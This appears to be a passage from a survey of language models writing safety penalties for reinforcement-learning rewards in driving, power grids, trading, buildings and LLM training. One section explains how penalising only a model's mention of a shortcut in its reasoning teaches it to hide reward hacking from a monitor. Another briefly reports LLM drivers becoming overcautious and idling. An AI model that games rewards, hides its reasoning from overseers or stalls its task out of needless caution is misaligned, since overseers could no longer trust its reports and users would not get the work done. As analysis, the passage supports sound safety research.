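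Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, retrained cars on REvolve's rewards in another simulator, CARLA, with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. They compared them with hand-written rewards and with their own method, in which a vision-language model judges risky scenes during training. The results on ten new routes were:

| Reward | Routes completed | Collisions per trial | Speed at collision (km/h) |
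|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, crashes only | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Hand-written, with speed, crashes, lane position and smoothness | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Hand-written, mainly smoothness | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| REvolve | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| REvolve Auto | 40% | 0.60 | 7.8 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The reward based only on crashes produced a car that averaged 0.45 km/h, much like the robot that learns to stand still. Huang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that reward code from language models cannot reliably produce safe driving in mixed traffic. Their table supports this, but the hand-written rewards that got the car moving did about as badly as the generated ones. The problem may be fixed reward code, whoever writes it, or using a reward in a simulator it wasn't written for.

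Their study also includes an example of wording that leaves out a hazard. An earlier method by the same group rewards the car when an overhead image matches the phrase "the road is clear with no car accidents" and penalizes it when the image matches a description of two collided cars. In a test of three methods without collision penalties, this one had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles but the most collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, at 608 over the training run compared with 476 for DriveVLM-RL. This difference would be expected from wording that doesn't mention pedestrians or riders, but it could be chance because the counts vary widely between runs.

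### Instructions to the driver

A language model that drives the car itself can be given the same safety request. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) prompts such models to put safety first and to treat any situation less than two seconds from a collision as dangerous. The models often slowed down or idled, and one received a speed score of just 0.05 on a fast simulated highway.

A driving model's response to instructions is poor evidence about safety clauses in reward prompts. The driving model receives the instruction at every decision, so new wording can change its behaviour immediately. A reward-writing model uses the instruction once, to choose terms and weights, and the policy that later drives never receives it. A model that is overcautious when driving might still write a weak penalty.

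Work on traffic signals can cause the same confusion. In *OracleTSC* (2026), a language model reads a description of the queues at a junction, explains its reasoning and chooses which direction gets a green light. Training adjusts the model using a reward that scores its output, but the model does not write that reward.

### Power grids

The most direct evidence comes from *RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which covers local grids with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators. A policy sets the output of these devices every 15 minutes to keep costs low. People wrote the cost term of the reward, and a language model, Qwen-Max, wrote only two penalties, one for voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value and one for overloaded lines.

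The prompt supplies the variables and the limits, and leaves the formulas and weights to the model. Before training, a test on a list of voltages and line loads checks that larger violations get larger penalties. After training, the model receives the cost, the number of violations and a rating of "good" or "bad", and revises its penalties.

| Grid | Penalties | Voltages outside the limits | Operating cost |
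|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | First version | 8.5% | 15.04 |
| 33 nodes | Final version | 0.14% | 15.12 |
| 33 nodes | None (conventional optimiser) | 0% | 11.83 |
| 69 nodes | First version | 4.5% | 25.73 |
| 69 nodes | Final version | 0.11% | 30.38 |
| 69 nodes | None (conventional optimiser) | 0% | 24.11 |

The smaller grid has 33 nodes, each with 96 voltage values a day, for a total of 3,168. About 270 of these were outside the limits with the first penalties and about 4 with the final ones. On the larger grid, reducing the violations raised costs by 18%. The conventional optimiser had lower costs and no violations, but Yang and colleagues treat it as a theoretical ideal because such methods need detailed modelling and heavy computation.

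The first penalties contained the right limits and grew with the size of the violation, but they were too weak. The request for safety in this study produced sensible code, which became effective once the violations were measured. Xue and colleagues similarly found with PROCO that the request to be conservative did little good without checks and feedback.

The study did not test a version without the safety request or one with a standard hand-written penalty. The second omission matters more, because the prompt already gives the limits, and an engineer could use them in one of several well-known formulas that the paper lists, such as the squared excess, and tune its weight. The study shows that the language model can do this with little help, but not that it does it better than an engineer.

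Yang and colleagues enforce some limits without passing them to the model. They restrict the policy's possible commands so that generators can't exceed their rated output. This is easy for a quantity the policy sets directly, but voltage depends on the state of the whole grid, so they limit it with a penalty instead.

### Trading, buildings, buses and games

There is less evidence from fields outside robotics. The closest example is *GIFT* (2026), in which a language model writes one reward term for a share portfolio and chooses a few risk rules from a library. The library includes rules against frequent trading, concentrated holdings and drawdown (the fall in value from the portfolio's previous peak). The original reward for returns remains in place. Choosing from a library avoids having to turn a vague word such as "prudent" into code, but the model can't choose a rule that the library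 lacks.

Well-known penalties also need the right weight. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trains a trading policy with this reward, which the paper doesn't attribute to a language model:

0.0001 · (change in value / starting value) − 0.1 · drawdown²

In the formula as printed, a gain of 1% of the starting value adds 0.000001 to the reward. Being 10% below the portfolio's peak subtracts 0.001 at every step, a thousand times as much. A policy optimized for this formula would do best by holding cash. A language model asked for a drawdown penalty could easily write the same formula, and a reviewer who checked only that the penalty was there would approve it.

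Heating and cooling control has a simple standard penalty. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalizes energy use and every degree outside 20 to 26 °C, added up over eight zones. One room at 12 °C therefore receives the same temperature penalty as eight rooms at 19 °C, although the cold room is much more dangerous for a frail person. This reward is also hand-written, and there appears to be no study in which a language model writes such a reward from a request for safety.

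In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Generic Bus Holding Control Strategies* (2024), a language model writes and revises reward code for deciding how long buses wait at stops. The prompt describes the task, the available variables and the output format, and later adds suggestions for improvement. None of these is a safety clause. Hazra and colleagues mention work by Kwon and others on negotiation games, in which the language model gives yes-or-no rewards itself instead of writing a reward function.

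### Written rules for language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and some of the rewards start as written rules. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for language models into three groups: models trained on people's or AI systems' preferences, rules that a program can check, and verdicts from a language model acting as judge. The last two resemble safety clauses because someone writes down what they want and a program or a model turns it into a number. This is only an analogy, because in most of these systems no model writes reward code from a prompt.

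Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, describe the step from rule to number formally. They define a mapping

M: 𝒳 → C

where 𝒳 is the set of rules in ordinary language and C is a cost function. A rule such as "Do not reveal private data" becomes a cost C(s, a), where s is the conversation so far and a is the next piece of text. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected total cost below a bound, with the kind of adjustable multiplier that ECO uses for a robot's energy.

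The mapping is the difficult part because a conversation has no variable for private data in the way that a simulator has one for a robot's torque. Chua and colleagues therefore learn the costs from examples of good and bad behaviour. For instance, a cost for toxicity could be a neural network that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic.

Examples can also be ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, the good answer names Paris as the capital of France, while the bad answer names Berlin and insults the user. That pair alone doesn't show whether the fault is the error or the insult, so the system needs other examples that separate the two. In a text-based navigation task, the learned constraints led to fewer violations when the danger zones moved.

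A learned constraint can also work without a reward. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) use texts labelled safe or unsafe to mark out a safe region among a model's internal states. Like a runtime filter on a robot's motors, their system acts while the model writes, moving any state outside the region back in with as little change as possible.

### Penalising the sign instead of the hazard

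A penalty can target a hazard itself or only a visible sign of it. The difference matters for language models that write down their reasoning. Suppose a developer wants to stop a form of reward hacking in which a model takes shortcuts to earn reward without a proper solution, but penalizes the model only when its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can then avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

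In this invented example, a shortcut earns a reward of 1 and a proper solution earns 0.8.

| | Proper solution | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.5 | **1.0** |
| Penalty of 0.5 for taking a shortcut | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model does best by not mentioning it, which removes the evidence a human monitor would look for. A penalty for taking the shortcut favours the proper solution, but it works only if the training system can detect shortcuts without relying on the model to report them.

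Robot rewards also often penalize a sign of a problem rather than the problem itself. Squared torque is a fairly good sign of motor heat because the two are physically linked. No physical law makes a model mention a shortcut it takes, and training can change whether it does. Some signs in robotics are almost as weak. For example, staying at the right height was treated as a sign of good walking, but a simulated humanoid managed it while rocking in place.

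### Which fields suit a safety clause

Three conditions favour using the method in a new field. The hazard should be measurable, so that the reward code can refer to it. A well-known standard penalty should exist, so that the language model has a sensible formula to start from. The simulator should be faithful enough that reducing the hazard in simulation also reduces it in reality. The first and third conditions resemble those for a single hazard in the previous section.

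| Field | Measurable hazard | Standard penalty | Faithful simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if the grid data are accurate |
| Heating and cooling | Mostly | Yes | Fairly, but each building differs |
| Driving | Crashes yes, risky situations poorly | Yes | Better for cars than for people |
| Traffic signals | Delays yes, crashes poorly | For delays | Fairly, for traffic flow |
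| Trading | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Games | Usually | Depends on the game | Yes |
| Language models | Rarely | No | Poor |

Power grids meet all three conditions best and provide the clearest results. Trading does not meet the simulator condition, because past prices don't react to the policy's orders and a policy trained on calm years may never have encountered a crash. Asking for caution in a crisis in the prompt only works if training includes a crisis.

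A computer game has no sim-to-real gap, since the game is itself the simulator. Asking for realism is therefore of little use unless the designer wants characters to move or behave naturally. Language models, by contrast, are trained on conversations that stand in for those with real users, who will ask things nobody anticipated.

Conditions are best for a safety clause when the hazard has a variable, a known limit and a standard formula, but the clause may add least there because an engineer can write the penalty in a few lines or use a bound instead. A language model's general knowledge would be most useful for hazards that are hard to list in advance, such as a child about to step into the road, but the reward code often has no variable for them.
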